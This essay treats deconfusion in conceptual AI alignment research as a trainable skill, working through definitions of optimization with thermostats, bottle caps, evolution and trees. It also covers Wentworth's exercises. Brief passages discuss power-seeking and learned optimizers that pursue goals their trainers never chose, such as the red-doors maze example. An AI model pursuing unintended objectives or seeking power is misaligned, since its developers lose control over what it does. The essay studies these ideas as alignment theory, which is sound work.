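# Deconfusion as a trainable skill in conceptual alignment research

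## What deconfusion is and what it would mean to train it

In AI safety research, deconfusion means turning a muddled concept into one that people can reason with. Nate Soares (2018) introduced the term in a research update from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his first example was infinity. At ten, Soares wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides.

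The second question is tricky. If 8 + ∞ = ∞, and infinity obeys the same rules as ordinary numbers, then subtracting infinity from both sides leaves 8 = 0. In Soares's telling, the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off than the child. Georg Cantor resolved the problem in the nineteenth century by replacing "how many?" with a different question: can the members of two collections be paired off with nothing left over? Suppose eight new objects are added to the numbers 0, 1, 2, …. Pairing the new objects with 0 to 7, and each old number n with n + 8, gives everything a partner. The two collections are therefore the same size, and 8 + ∞ = ∞ is true. The mistake is in the subtraction, because "infinity minus infinity" has no single value. Removing every number from 8 upwards from 0, 1, 2, … leaves eight numbers, while removing only the even numbers leaves infinitely many, even though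 the two removed collections are the same size. Infinity therefore can't be cancelled from both sides of an equation.

By twenty, Soares no longer had this trouble. He had learned concepts that mathematicians worked out only after the time of Cantor's predecessors, though he had not become a better mathematician than they were. Soares defines deconfusion as, roughly, whatever makes it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The *Deconfusion* page on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion, defines the word narrowly as a branch of AI alignment research and broadly as the same sort of work on any subject.

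### Why MIRI thought alignment needed it

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Issa Rice and David Manheim, 2022) describes AI alignment as the technical problem of designing, training and testing highly capable AI systems so that they produce all and only the outcomes their creators want. Statements of the problem rely on a few words that are less clear than they sound. An agent is, loosely, a system that acts to bring something about, and its goal is what it acts to bring about. Optimization is steering some part of the world towards outcomes that would otherwise be unlikely. Usage is still unsettled. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a tradition in which some writers identify intelligence with optimization while others prefer the psychological language of goals, and in which a system's actual goals may differ from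 the ones its designers specified.

Soares admitted that if someone pressed him to explain "optimization" or "aiming" an AI system, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense, and he took this as a sign that he was still confused. He worried that developers could build very powerful AI anyway, much as evolution produced human minds without any understanding of minds, and would then need to direct a system they couldn't describe precisely.

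One of his examples shows what it is like to have such a confusion. Some alignment difficulties seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world, rather than about a board as the Go-playing program AlphaGo does, but it is hard to say what the difference is. It can't be that the system considers possibilities that literally include reality, because ancient humans reasoned well about the world without any notion of physical equations. Perhaps the system must contain a small model of the whole of reality, but then we would have to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard doesn't. Soares left the question open and suspected that it was badly posed.

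Soares gave logical induction as an example of successful deconfusion. It is a MIRI result on how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to do this, even in principle. That change excited Soares more than any particular theorem or algorithm in the paper. He also complained that such progress is hard to publish, because the clarified statement usually sounds obvious once made.

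This work is part of what Adam Shimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, calls conceptual alignment research, which means clarifying the problem and looking for approaches to it, rather than testing ideas by experiment or adapting existing machine learning. It gets very little feedback. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) contrasts it with fields where researchers can track progress by watching a number go up, and with ordinary science, where researchers can check their judgement using experiments and formal methods. Conceptual researchers think, argue and come to a view, but they get no later result that shows whether they were right. Carlsmith rates humanity's record at judging such work as fairly weak, citing persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics. Mathematics helps only partly, because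 a proof can settle whether a theorem about agents follows from a definition of "agent", but not whether the definition captures what people were worried about.

Some people who do this work don't miss experiments. In *Agent foundations*, an essay on the branch of alignment theory that seeks precise accounts of agents, goals and optimization, Alex Altair (2025) reports never having felt the need for one. Altair argues that the powerful agents this theory is about do not exist yet, and that researchers lack understanding of information they already have. A commenter on the essay objects that humans and current AI models are both available and somewhat agent-like, and that a theory explaining nothing about either is unlikely to be right about anything stronger. The objection seems fair, at least as a demand on finished theories, but it is less helpful to someone still working out what the theory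 should be about.

Whether deconfusion helps alignment at all is disputed. Rice and Manheim sorted out the arguments over "highly reliable agent designs" (HRAD), MIRI's mathematical research on idealised reasoners and decision-makers. According to the deconfusion argument, people who are less confused about agency will be better able to foresee, detect and fix safety problems, even if the work never produces an exact theory, and there is no hope of alignment without that understanding. According to more ambitious arguments, the same research will produce an exact theory, good enough to build at least one advanced system that its makers understand, or even to predict how an arbitrary one will behave. Richard Ngo replied that work on machine learning or cognitive psychology also clears up confusion, perhaps more efficiently. Rohin Shah objected that a loose theory of rationality would have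 to improve people's grasp of machine learning, which would then have to improve the eventual AI system, and that loose theories are not reliable over that many steps. But in a comment on Issa Rice's *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020), Shah welcomed deconfusion that bears directly on AI safety, such as seeing what is wrong with "we could just unplug it".

Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in the comments on Shimi's post, replied to the general doubt with an analogy. He said nobody expects decision theory to appear in the final design, but people who are confused about whether chess is computable are in no position to search efficiently for good chess programs. The analogy gives a reason to treat confusion as a bad sign, but it doesn't show that decision theory is the best place to start, which is the claim Ngo denies. A more recent critique from inside the field, *“We are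 confused about agency”*, disputes the premise. It argues that several disciplines already share powerful concepts for describing agents, so "confused" is probably the wrong word (with about 65% confidence), and that researchers should name narrower puzzles, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. One reply was that a biologist before Darwin could have said much the same about life. These disputes matter less to the question of training than one might expect. Carlsmith reports that some people think conceptual work is basically irrelevant to alignment, and they have no reason to train anybody in it. But Ngo, Shah and *“We are confused about agency”* all favor clearing up some confusions, and disagree with MIRI about which ones to take on and with what tools.

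### Handles, languages and translations

Soares's definition describes the goal of deconfusion but not how to reach it. Adam Shimi tried to fill this gap in *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021), after realising that his doctoral thesis on distributed computing, which had puzzled his colleagues, had been deconfusion. He describes deconfusion as reducing whatever is confusing to ideas we already understand better, with an application in mind.

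Early readers objected that some deconfusion has no application, and Shimi answered that anything counts as one, including curiosity. Requiring an application therefore excludes almost nothing, so the requirement works better as advice. Someone who asks what a clearer concept of agency is for can stop looking for the essence of agency and look for a version that serves that purpose.

The reduction works through what Shimi calls conceptual tools. It produces a **handle**, an account of the confusing concept in clearer terms, so called because it gives people something to grip and criticise. His examples include Alex Turner's definition of power-seeking. People had long argued informally that AI systems with all sorts of goals would try to gain power. Turner defined power in Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards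 along the way. The power of a state is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. This definition makes "most goals lead to power-seeking" a statement that people can refute or prove, perhaps only under certain conditions.

Shimi also counts non-mathematical things as handles, including lists of representative examples and even stories, such as Paul Christiano's account of how alignment might fail. He is dismissive of formalism for its own sake, since he thinks anyone can produce a formal definition with a little practice. In his view, the hard part is arguing that the definition captures the original concept and that the same argument wouldn't lead to any rival definition.

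A researcher trying to build a handle sometimes finds that several basic notions are missing. The researcher then has to build a **language**, a set of terms that other people can use to make handles. Shimi's less obvious example is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. *Risks from Learned Optimization* separates the objective that a training process selects for from the objective that the trained system itself pursues, if it pursues one. "Is this system aligned?" then becomes two questions: whether the training objective is the right one, and whether the system adopted it. Neither question has an answer yet, but two people who disagree can find out which one they disagree about. Shimi's rule of thumb is that a handle serves the application as it stands, while a language has to clarify something else first.

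A **translation** avoids much of this work by connecting the confusing subject to a field where others have already done it. Shimi knew of no example in alignment and took one from Claude Shannon's master's thesis, which linked electrical circuits to Boolean logic. Two switches in series act as "and", because current passes only if both are closed, and two in parallel act as "or", because current passes if either is closed. An engineer can therefore simplify a circuit by writing down the corresponding formula and simplifying that.

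Shimi does not count it as deconfusion when someone who is confused in the everyday sense studies a textbook that already answers all their questions, even if this takes months. For the same reason, he excludes most distillation, which explains existing research more clearly, though he allows that an explainer occasionally improves the concept itself. He also excludes most proposed solutions to alignment, and work on problems that someone has already defined well.

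Deconfusion resembles conceptual engineering, the philosophical practice of designing concepts for a purpose instead of looking for their essence. Shimi concedes that building handles is pretty close to it. He keeps the separate name because he doesn't see languages and translations as part of conceptual engineering, because few people would call writing a story about AI failure "engineering", and because he wants to avoid the debates attached to the philosophers' term. The last two reasons are only about the label, and a philosopher might well dispute the first. The philosophical work could still be useful to someone designing a course in deconfusion.

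### Passing on a concept and training a skill

By Shimi's standard, the ten-year-old Soares needed a book on set theory rather than deconfusion. Mathematicians in 1700 needed deconfusion because no such book existed, and Cantor later did the deconfusion.

The infinity example therefore contains two different achievements. Cantor clarified a concept that nobody had clarified before, and much later Soares learned the result. Soares's claim that "deconfusion can be transferred between people" is about passing on the result, and so are his other examples. Michael Faraday had sound intuitions about electromagnetism that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations, which students have learned ever since. Soares adds that a fourteen-year-old can skip the muddled arguments about AI risk of the 1990s by reading Nick Bostrom's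 *Superintelligence*. These examples are good evidence that people can easily pass on a clarified concept once it exists, but not that they can pass on the ability to produce one. Physics departments have taught Maxwell's equations to a very large number of people, but few of them have gone on to clarify another subject the way Maxwell clarified electromagnetism.

Training the skill would mean something more demanding: a person could take up a concept that no one has clarified, with no teacher who knows the answer, and make more progress than they would have made without the training. Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) contains a suitable test question: how can one tell whether a machine learning system is, or contains, an agent? A mentee who can recite the best current answers has learned something useful, but having the skill means being able to find the flaw in those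 answers and propose a better one. Even a mentee who can do this may not have learned it from the mentor.

*Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Carrick Flynn, 2017), which Soares cites, gives a reason to doubt that deconfusion can be trained. It describes much the same activity under the name "disentanglement research". Flynn had spent more than a year recruiting for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had tried the work without success, and had watched more capable people struggle with it. Flynn concluded that it takes a distinct aptitude, which is rare and only loosely related to other talents. Flynn could recognise good disentanglement once someone had finished it but could not explain how they did it, and the only useful predictor Flynn knew of was having done it before. The post is one recruiter's impression, and it now carries a note that its author no longer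 endorses it. Even if disentanglement does take a rare aptitude, training might still help. Flynn compares it to an aptitude for languages, and people without much of that still learn languages when taught.

MIRI mostly selected people who already suited the work. Soares recalls that it used to need "relatively atypical" mathematicians whose research taste closely matched its own. By 2018 it could relax this somewhat, because newer research directions made it clearer what to do next. Shimi was more hopeful about teaching. He wanted to find out which skills deconfusion requires and how people learn them, and thought the answer might one day fill a textbook, though in 2021 he said he was far from having one. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of deconfusion training since.

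A mentor who wants to train deconfusion has one practical option, which is to use a concept that somebody has already clarified and withhold the answer. For example, the mentor could ask someone who has never heard of Cantor what "just as many" should mean for infinite collections. That person would be roughly where mathematicians were in 1700, but the mentor could tell a promising move from a dead end and immediately say which it was. The weakness is that the mentor chose the problem knowing that it has a neat solution, and *"We are confused about agency"* expresses doubt that agency has one.

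## Thermostats, bottle caps and evolution as exercises on optimization

Researchers still disagree about what "optimization" should mean, so a mentor who sets it as an exercise has no agreed answer to give, but can supply awkward cases. The mentee proposes a definition, the mentor produces something that fits it but plainly isn't an optimizer (or the reverse), and the mentee revises the definition and works out what the revision makes worse. A thermostat, a bottle cap and biological evolution are good cases for this. Researchers used them to argue with one another rather than to teach, and nobody seems to have measured what learners gain from them.

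### Does a thermostat want anything?

A natural first definition is that a system wants an outcome if it acts to bring that outcome about. A thermostat fits this definition because it switches the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so either it wants a warm room or the definition is too broad.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave the thermostat three beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal (the room should be OK). He granted that nobody needs this language to understand a thermostat, but maintained, partly as a provocation, that it is legitimate. He also thought it could help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water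 was cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve. The philosopher John Searle called McCarthy's claim his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for the computer (quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air*, 2024). The two agreed about how a thermostat works but disagreed about what "belief" requires, and that is the question a mentee needs to notice and work on.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) offers a repair. In Dennett's "intentional stance", we predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and desire in its situation, and assuming it will do whatever serves those desires. On his view, anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict this way really is a believer. He tests this on the lectern in his lecture room by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to remain there. This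 correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. To exclude the lectern, Dennett requires the stance to give us predictive power that we didn't already have. The lectern fails this requirement because we already knew it would do nothing and made up its beliefs to match.

Under Dennett's intentional stance, whether something has beliefs seems to depend on who is asking. An engineer can predict a thermostat from its wiring, and brilliant enough Martian physicists could predict people from their particles. Dennett denies that people would then stop being believers. There are countless ways to move one's fingers and vocal cords to order 500 shares of General Motors, and the market responds to all of them in the same way. Martians who tracked only particles would miss that pattern. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact. A thermostat has little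 pattern to miss, and Dennett regards it as about as degenerate a case of belief as is worth considering. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different equipment, so its internal states have very little to do with heat in particular.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a different repair, a "unity condition", under which talk of goals is worthwhile when it groups behaviours that no single mechanism groups. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and no one chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because one switch explains everything it does. This repair also has a drawback, since a biologist who discovered a single mechanism behind all of an animal's food-seeking would have to stop saying that the animal wanted food.

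Dennett also describes a series of upgrades that would make a good follow-up exercise. The thermostat gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, then an ear, then enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold when told it is in Winnipeg in December. It also gets the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The mentee has to say at which upgrade the answer changes, and why. Dennett thinks each addition makes the device harder to reuse for any other job, and so makes its states more definitely about heat and about this room. A mentee who can't find the point where wanting begins has a reason to doubt that wanting should have a yes-or-no definition.

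### The thermostat with numbers

"Optimizing" sounds less mental than "wanting", and it has definitions that a mentee can calculate with. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of possible outcomes from best to worst. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the process reached, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The optimization power, in bits, is

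−log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes).

Each extra bit means a target half the size.

McCarthy's thermostat switches the heating on one degree below its setting and off one degree above. Suppose it is set to 20 °C and that, without it, the room would be equally likely to be at any temperature from 0 to 32 °C. Temperatures closer to 20 rank higher. When the room is at 19 or 21, the temperatures that rank at least as high span 2 of the 32 degrees, a share of 1/16, so the thermostat scores 4 bits. At 20.5, the share is 1/32 and the score is 5 bits.

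The mentee should then vary the assumptions. If the uncontrolled room could have been anywhere from −12 to 52 °C, the 4 bits become 5, although the thermostat is the same. In a house that would never get above 12 °C in winter without heating, the share is zero and the score is infinite. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the score depends heavily on the choice of prior, a view of what would have happened without optimization. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the formula has no term for the number of trials. The thermostat gets its 4 bits whether it warms the room in ten minutes or uses a month's gas to do it.

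Yudkowsky's second requirement is that there be no better description that avoids mentioning optimization. If a coin always comes up heads, we can say that without adding that the coin is optimizing for heads. Optimization is the better explanation when we can't predict the intermediate steps but can predict a narrow final result. Whether the thermostat meets this requirement depends on the observer. Someone with the wiring diagram and a record of the temperature can predict every click, while someone who knows only that the family keeps opening windows can't predict the clicks but can still predict that the room will be at about 20 °C. Yudkowsky accepts this and describes the criterion as more about knowledge than physics.

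Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization without a ranking or an observer. An optimizing system is a physical system that tends to move from anywhere in a broad set of configurations, its basin of attraction, into a smaller target set, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong result.

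Flint's definition applies to whole systems, so the mentee has to include the room, the heater and the fuel along with the thermostat. Suppose it is 5 °C outside, and the room gains 2 degrees an hour with the heating on and loses 1 degree an hour with it off. A room that starts at 12 °C warms for four and a half hours until it reaches 21, cools for two hours to 19, warms for one hour to 21, and then repeats that three-hour cycle. A room that starts at 30 °C takes nine hours to cool into the same band. The basin includes at least the range from 0 to 32 °C, and the target set is 19 to 21 °C. If an open window lets the temperature drop to 14, the room is back in the band two and a half hours after someone shuts it.

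So the heated room is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, but only within limits, because on a 28 °C day the thermostat turns the heating off and the room stays hot. Flint also asks how easily a system can be retargeted. Turning the dial from 20 to 17 °C moves the target set to 16–18 °C, but no comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

A drawback of Flint's repaired definition is that it also counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one. In another exercise, one participant offered a thermostat as an example of a stable equilibrium, which is close to how Flint sees it. A reviewer in the comments on Flint's essay points out that the definition is the "attractor" of dynamical systems theory and leaves out learning, the ability to steer without knowing in advance what sort of world one is in. "Optimization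 risks" in this sense would include pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI, though they need very different solutions. The essay also contains a slip that a careful mentee could find. Flint denies that a satellite in orbit is an optimizing system, because it does not return to its old orbit after a push, but later uses one as an example of a system looping within its target set.

### A bottle cap that does no optimizing

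Another definition that occurs to many people is that a system optimizes for an outcome to the extent that the outcome is much better than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Daniel Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, tested this on an example that Abram Demski had suggested in conversation. Water stays in a bottle much more reliably with the cap on, so by this definition the cap is optimizing for keeping the water in. Filan thinks it isn't, because the cap is a rigid object and whoever designed it did the optimizing.

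Yudkowsky's formula makes the bottle cap example look even stranger. If each water molecule were equally likely to be inside or outside the bottle, the chance of finding all N inside would be 1 in 2ᴺ, which is N bits. Half a litre of water contains about 1.7 × 10²⁵ molecules, so the cap scores about 1.7 × 10²⁵ bits, compared with the thermostat's four. Only Yudkowsky's second requirement keeps the cap from counting as an optimizer, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of it than "an optimizer". Filan was uncomfortable with excluding the cap this way, because some systems that fall short of optimal in complicated ways are still easy to predict from their source code, and surely those could be optimizers.

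Filan therefore added a case with no short description, his own liver. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine anything the liver could do to make his bank balance much higher. It still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

Commenters on the post tried several repairs. One suggested that the cap and the liver are *downstream* of an optimizer. A reply objected that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns. Another commenter required a system to sense something, to have at least two options, and to connect the two in a way that tends to improve the outcome. The cap fails because it senses nothing and has only one option, and the liver fails because it senses blood, not bank accounts. The thermostat passes, and so does a bubble in boiling water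 if going somewhere else counts as an "option". A third suggestion was to imagine a superintelligent bottle cap, with manufacturing arms, that stayed on the bottle whatever anyone did to remove it. An ordinary cap may not count as an optimizer because it stays on in far fewer circumstances.

Flint excludes the bottle cap for a related reason. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. He declines to answer the question about the liver because, he argues, asking which part of a working human is "the optimizer" is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

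That may be right, but it doesn't help with Filan's original problem. He worried that programmers might train a neural network to control something without realising that the network itself had begun optimizing for something they never chose. He wanted a definition that someone could check against the code *before running it*. Flint's method examines how the whole system responds to disturbances, and the network is only part of that system.

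*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reuses the bottle cap example and defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The cap is optimized because its designer searched through possible tools, but it is not an optimizer because it does no searching itself. McCarthy's thermostat is not an optimizer either, because it follows two switching rules and never compares alternatives. A controller that simulated several heating schedules for the coming night and chose the best would be an optimizer, even if nobody in the room could tell it from the thermostat.

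The search definition suits Filan's purpose better than the others, but it is incomplete. Hubinger and colleagues care about search because they expect a system that searches to pursue some coherent objective, but they admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing one. In a later review of his post, Filan said he knew of no definition that avoided the counterexamples and that people could apply by inspecting a system's mechanism.

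Filan also found that the with-and-without definition fails in the other direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows a thought experiment from moral philosophy, in which someone usually decides to commit a crime while a bystander waits, ready to force the decision if it goes the other way. The criminal seems responsible even though the crime would have happened regardless. An office with a backup thermostat that takes over whenever the main one stops has the same structure. Removing the main thermostat doesn't change the temperature, even though it had been doing all the regulating.

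### Evolution has no model of its target

After the bottle cap, a mentee may decide that an optimizer must in some sense know what it is looking for. Evolution is the counterexample because, as Soares noted, it produced human minds without understanding them. The obvious fix is to drop the requirement of foresight and require only that a process generates variants and keeps the ones that do better.

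Calling evolution an optimizer fits uneasily with the search definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. When engineers train a neural network, a computer calculates a score and adjusts the network to improve that score. In nature, some organisms leave more descendants than others, but nothing calculates their fitness. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless treat evolution as a "base optimizer", their term for a process that searches for and produces another system, though they concede in a footnote that the analogy won't survive intense scrutiny. The mentee can either loosen the requirement that the objective be explicitly represented or accept that evolution is an optimizer only by analogy.

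The other two definitions are also hard to apply to evolution. A stretch of ten DNA letters has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If 16 of them work at least as well as the one that evolved, the share is 1/65,536 and Yudkowsky's formula gives a score of 16 bits. But "work as well" assumes a fixed environment, and a sequence that helps in a desert may be useless in a rainforest. Flint's target set has the same problem, because it changes whenever predators improve and their prey have to adapt. Flint calls life on Earth an optimizing system but doesn't specify its target set.

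The mentee can also use evolution to test definitions of a system's *goal*. Suppose they define it as whatever the process that made the system was selecting for. A human's goal would then be to pass on genes, and people who use birth control would be failing at it. But according to Soares, human brains optimize for things that "merely correlated with genetic fitness", and people have found ways to get those things, such as eating ice cream, that don't help them pass on their genes.

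Hubinger and colleagues give a simpler version. Engineers train a program to find doors in mazes, and in every training maze the doors are red. A program that heads for doors and a program that heads for red things score equally well. The two behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, which they don't encounter until after training.

A mentee might next try to infer the goal from behaviour, choosing whatever objective the system's actions serve best. But everything has such an objective. A bottle cap perfectly serves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and Dennett's lectern perfectly serves that of staying where it is. Hubinger and colleagues exclude such objectives by distinguishing them from the objective that a system actually uses in its search. Finding that objective requires looking inside the system again, which is hard with a neural network and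 harder with a brain.

### Where the definitions disagree

The table includes a tree alongside the three cases because the definitions conflict so clearly on it. Flint considers a tree a good optimizing system because it can grow a new trunk if cut down at the base. Hubinger and colleagues say plants aren't trying to achieve anything and just follow rules that evolution selected in advance. Where nobody has published a verdict on a case, the table's entry follows from the definition as written.

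| Case | Yudkowsky: improbably good outcome, no simpler description | Flint: broad basin, small target set, recovery from disturbance | Hubinger and colleagues: internal search with an explicit objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 4 bits in the example; counts only for an observer who can't predict the switching | Yes, together with the room and heater | No, it compares no alternatives |
| Bottle cap | Enormous score, but no, because a simpler description exists | No, the target set is as large as the basin | No, it is optimized but not an optimizer |
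| Evolution | Yes, for a fixed environment | Unclear, because the target set moves | Treated as one, though the objective isn't explicit |
| Tree | Probably yes: the branches are unpredictable, the full-grown tree isn't | Yes | No |

Some newer work would change these entries. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a system uses the abilities it has. The score is how far the system performs above a baseline that doesn't use those abilities, divided by how far above that baseline it could perform if it used them fully. If switching the heating at random keeps a room in its target band 10% of the time, and the thermostat keeps it there 100% of the time, the thermostat scores (100 − 10)/(100 − 10) = 1, the maximum. A much cleverer controller that could reach 100% but reaches only 55% scores 0.5. By this measure the thermostat is completely goal-directed,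 though not very capable. The bottle cap has no score, because it can do only one thing and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) would change the thermostat's "yes" under Flint's definition to a "no", at least if the question is whether the thermostat has a goal of its own. It ties goals to self-maintenance, in which a living system acts to preserve the conditions for its own survival. Returning to a stable state after a disturbance is not enough, and neither is having a target that a designer assigned. Whoever turns the dial sets the thermostat's target, and nothing happens to the thermostat if the room freezes, so a tree looks like a much better candidate for having its own goals.

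Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) propose a more radical revision in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They examine a measure on which behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that people can predict it by assuming it is optimal for that goal. The standard example is a mouse heading for cheese in a maze. Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Wandering at random is then indistinguishable from pursuing the black hole, and whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the modeller represents its choices. They also ask whether the original mouse's goal was this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. The thermostat's goal is ambiguous in the same way. In ordinary conditions, "keep the room at 20 °C" and "keep the sensor at 20 °C" predict the same behaviour. A mentor can show the difference by putting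 a candle next to the sensor, which keeps the heating off while the room gets colder.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system. Every entry in the table would then need the qualifier "relative to this model". Their examples support adding that qualifier. It is less clear that they make goal-directedness subjective, since Dennett would reply that people choose the model but not how well it fits.

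### Learning the verdicts without the skill

The bottle cap quickly shows that a definition of optimization is bad, but it doesn't help much in choosing a better one. A mentee can exclude the cap by requiring a simpler description, senses and options, a target set smaller than the basin, or internal search. All four requirements exclude the cap, so the mentor has to bring in a case on which they differ. The thermostat has a sensor and two options but does no search, and the tree regrows without any part that clearly controls the process.

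There is little evidence that the cases help anyone, and it comes from people who were already in the field. A reviewer of Filan's post wrote that the bottle cap helped to motivate the approach of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and another reader said the discussion sharpened their sense of what is and isn't an optimizer. Filan himself thought the post had not started a fruitful public conversation, and that any value it had came from changing other people's thinking.

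Mentees can also do well at these exercises without learning to deconfuse anything, by memorizing verdicts such as "bottle caps aren't optimizers" from the table above. One precaution is to have mentees write down a definition before they hear the case. Another is to alter the case until the verdict changes, and to ask which alteration mattered. The superintelligent bottle cap, the thermostat that plans the night's heating and the office with a backup thermostat are all useful for this. Memorizing the standard answers doesn't help with these variations until they become standard too, so a mentor who wants to assess a mentee needs cases the mentee has never seen.

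People also dispute the verdicts, and a mentee who has memorized that the bottle cap is a "no" may never get as far as having that argument. One commenter on Filan's post argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize things, and compared bacteria to the bubbles in a pot of boiling water, which also grow, divide and die. On this view, the bubbles seem less alive only because we understand them. Someone replied that a simple optimization algorithm still seems to be optimizing even when we understand it down to the physical level.

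The right verdict may also depend on what the definition is for. Yudkowsky wanted to infer from an outcome that something powerful had produced it. He could still do that even if talk of optimization became unnecessary once somebody could predict the machine in detail. Filan wanted to decide from a program's source code whether it was safe to run, so a concept that no longer applies once someone has the source code was useless to him. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends that people stop debating whether AI systems "are agents" and ask how much sense it makes to treat a given system as one, based on the information available. That seems good advice for predicting a system whose behaviour people can already observe, but it is worse advice for Filan, who wanted to judge a program before it ran.

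A mentee whose definition has failed can always claim it was meant for a different purpose. The remedy is to state the purpose first, specifically enough that a definition could fail to serve it. Filan did this, so he could later report that nobody had yet produced the definition he asked for.

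## Exercises in generating examples

A mentor supplies the thermostat and bottle cap examples. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, designed two exercises in which mentees have to find their own. In one, they look for new examples of an idea they have just learned. In the other, they think of a concrete example for every abstract sentence they read or hear.

### Finding three new examples

Wentworth's *Framing Practicum* (2021) is a series of LessWrong posts that each teach one frame, a general pattern that suggests which questions to ask of a system and what to ignore. His post on stable equilibrium begins with a marble in a round bowl. The marble eventually settles at the bottom wherever it starts, and settles there again if someone pokes it. Wentworth then gives two signs to look for in other systems: they return to normal after a poke, or they stay suspiciously similar over the long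 run despite a lot of short-run noise.

The marble also shows which questions to ask. Someone who wants to know where it will be in an hour can ignore small pokes, because their effects die out. But they need to know about anything that moves the resting place, such as tipping the bowl, and about pushes hard enough to knock the marble out of the bowl.

The learner must then come up with three examples of stable equilibrium that don't resemble any they have seen. Wentworth recommends saying what the equilibrium is and naming a few pokes the system would recover from. In a bonus task, the learner works out what could shift the equilibrium in each example and what they can safely ignore. Both tasks together should take half an hour at most.

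Wentworth compares using a frame to a habit with a trigger and an action. The trigger is noticing that a situation fits the pattern, and the action is asking the questions that go with it. Finding the three examples trains the trigger, and the bonus task trains the action. He thinks the trigger is harder, because people who know a mathematical idea well often don't notice when it applies. This is why the examples have to be new, since a learner who offers a pendulum has probably remembered it from a physics lesson. One participant reported having to avoid physics and markets entirely to feel they were finding examples rather than remembering them.

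The examples don't have to be good, useful or even correct. Wentworth wrote that posting wrong things in public is scary but a very fast way to learn. He promised to upvote every complete answer by default, asked commenters to build on promising ideas instead of tearing apart weak ones, and said he would remove unkind comments. These rules make sense for people trying to get away from familiar examples, since anyone afraid of being wrong will go back to them. But the rules also mean learners may never find out that an example was wrong, unless they check for themselves what happens after a poke.

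### A round on stable equilibrium

The challenge drew 22 answers. One participant suggested the number of houses on fire in a city, which is usually close to zero and which firefighters bring back down whenever it rises. This example shares only the pattern with a marble, which is what Wentworth asked for. The same participant suggested the salt level in human blood and said that the liver removes any excess. The kidneys do most of this, but the example still works.

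The participant's third example, a very heavy rock, is less convincing. A rock stays where it is, but if a truck drags it ten metres down the road, it doesn't come back. Someone replied by considering the rock's weight. If the rock gets caked in mud, the mud eventually rubs off and the weight returns to normal, but if a piece breaks off, the weight stays lower. A car is a better example, because its owner refuels it and replaces worn parts. Wentworth's rules protected the weak rock example from criticism, and it led to a useful distinction between staying the same and returning to normal after a change in either direction.

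Two participants disagreed about whether orbits were an example. One listed the planets, because a planet stays on an elliptical path around the sun after a small disturbance. The other considered orbits but rejected them, because a push changes an orbit permanently. Both were right about the physics. The question has no answer until someone specifies whether the state that must survive small pushes is being in some orbit around the sun or being in exactly the original one.

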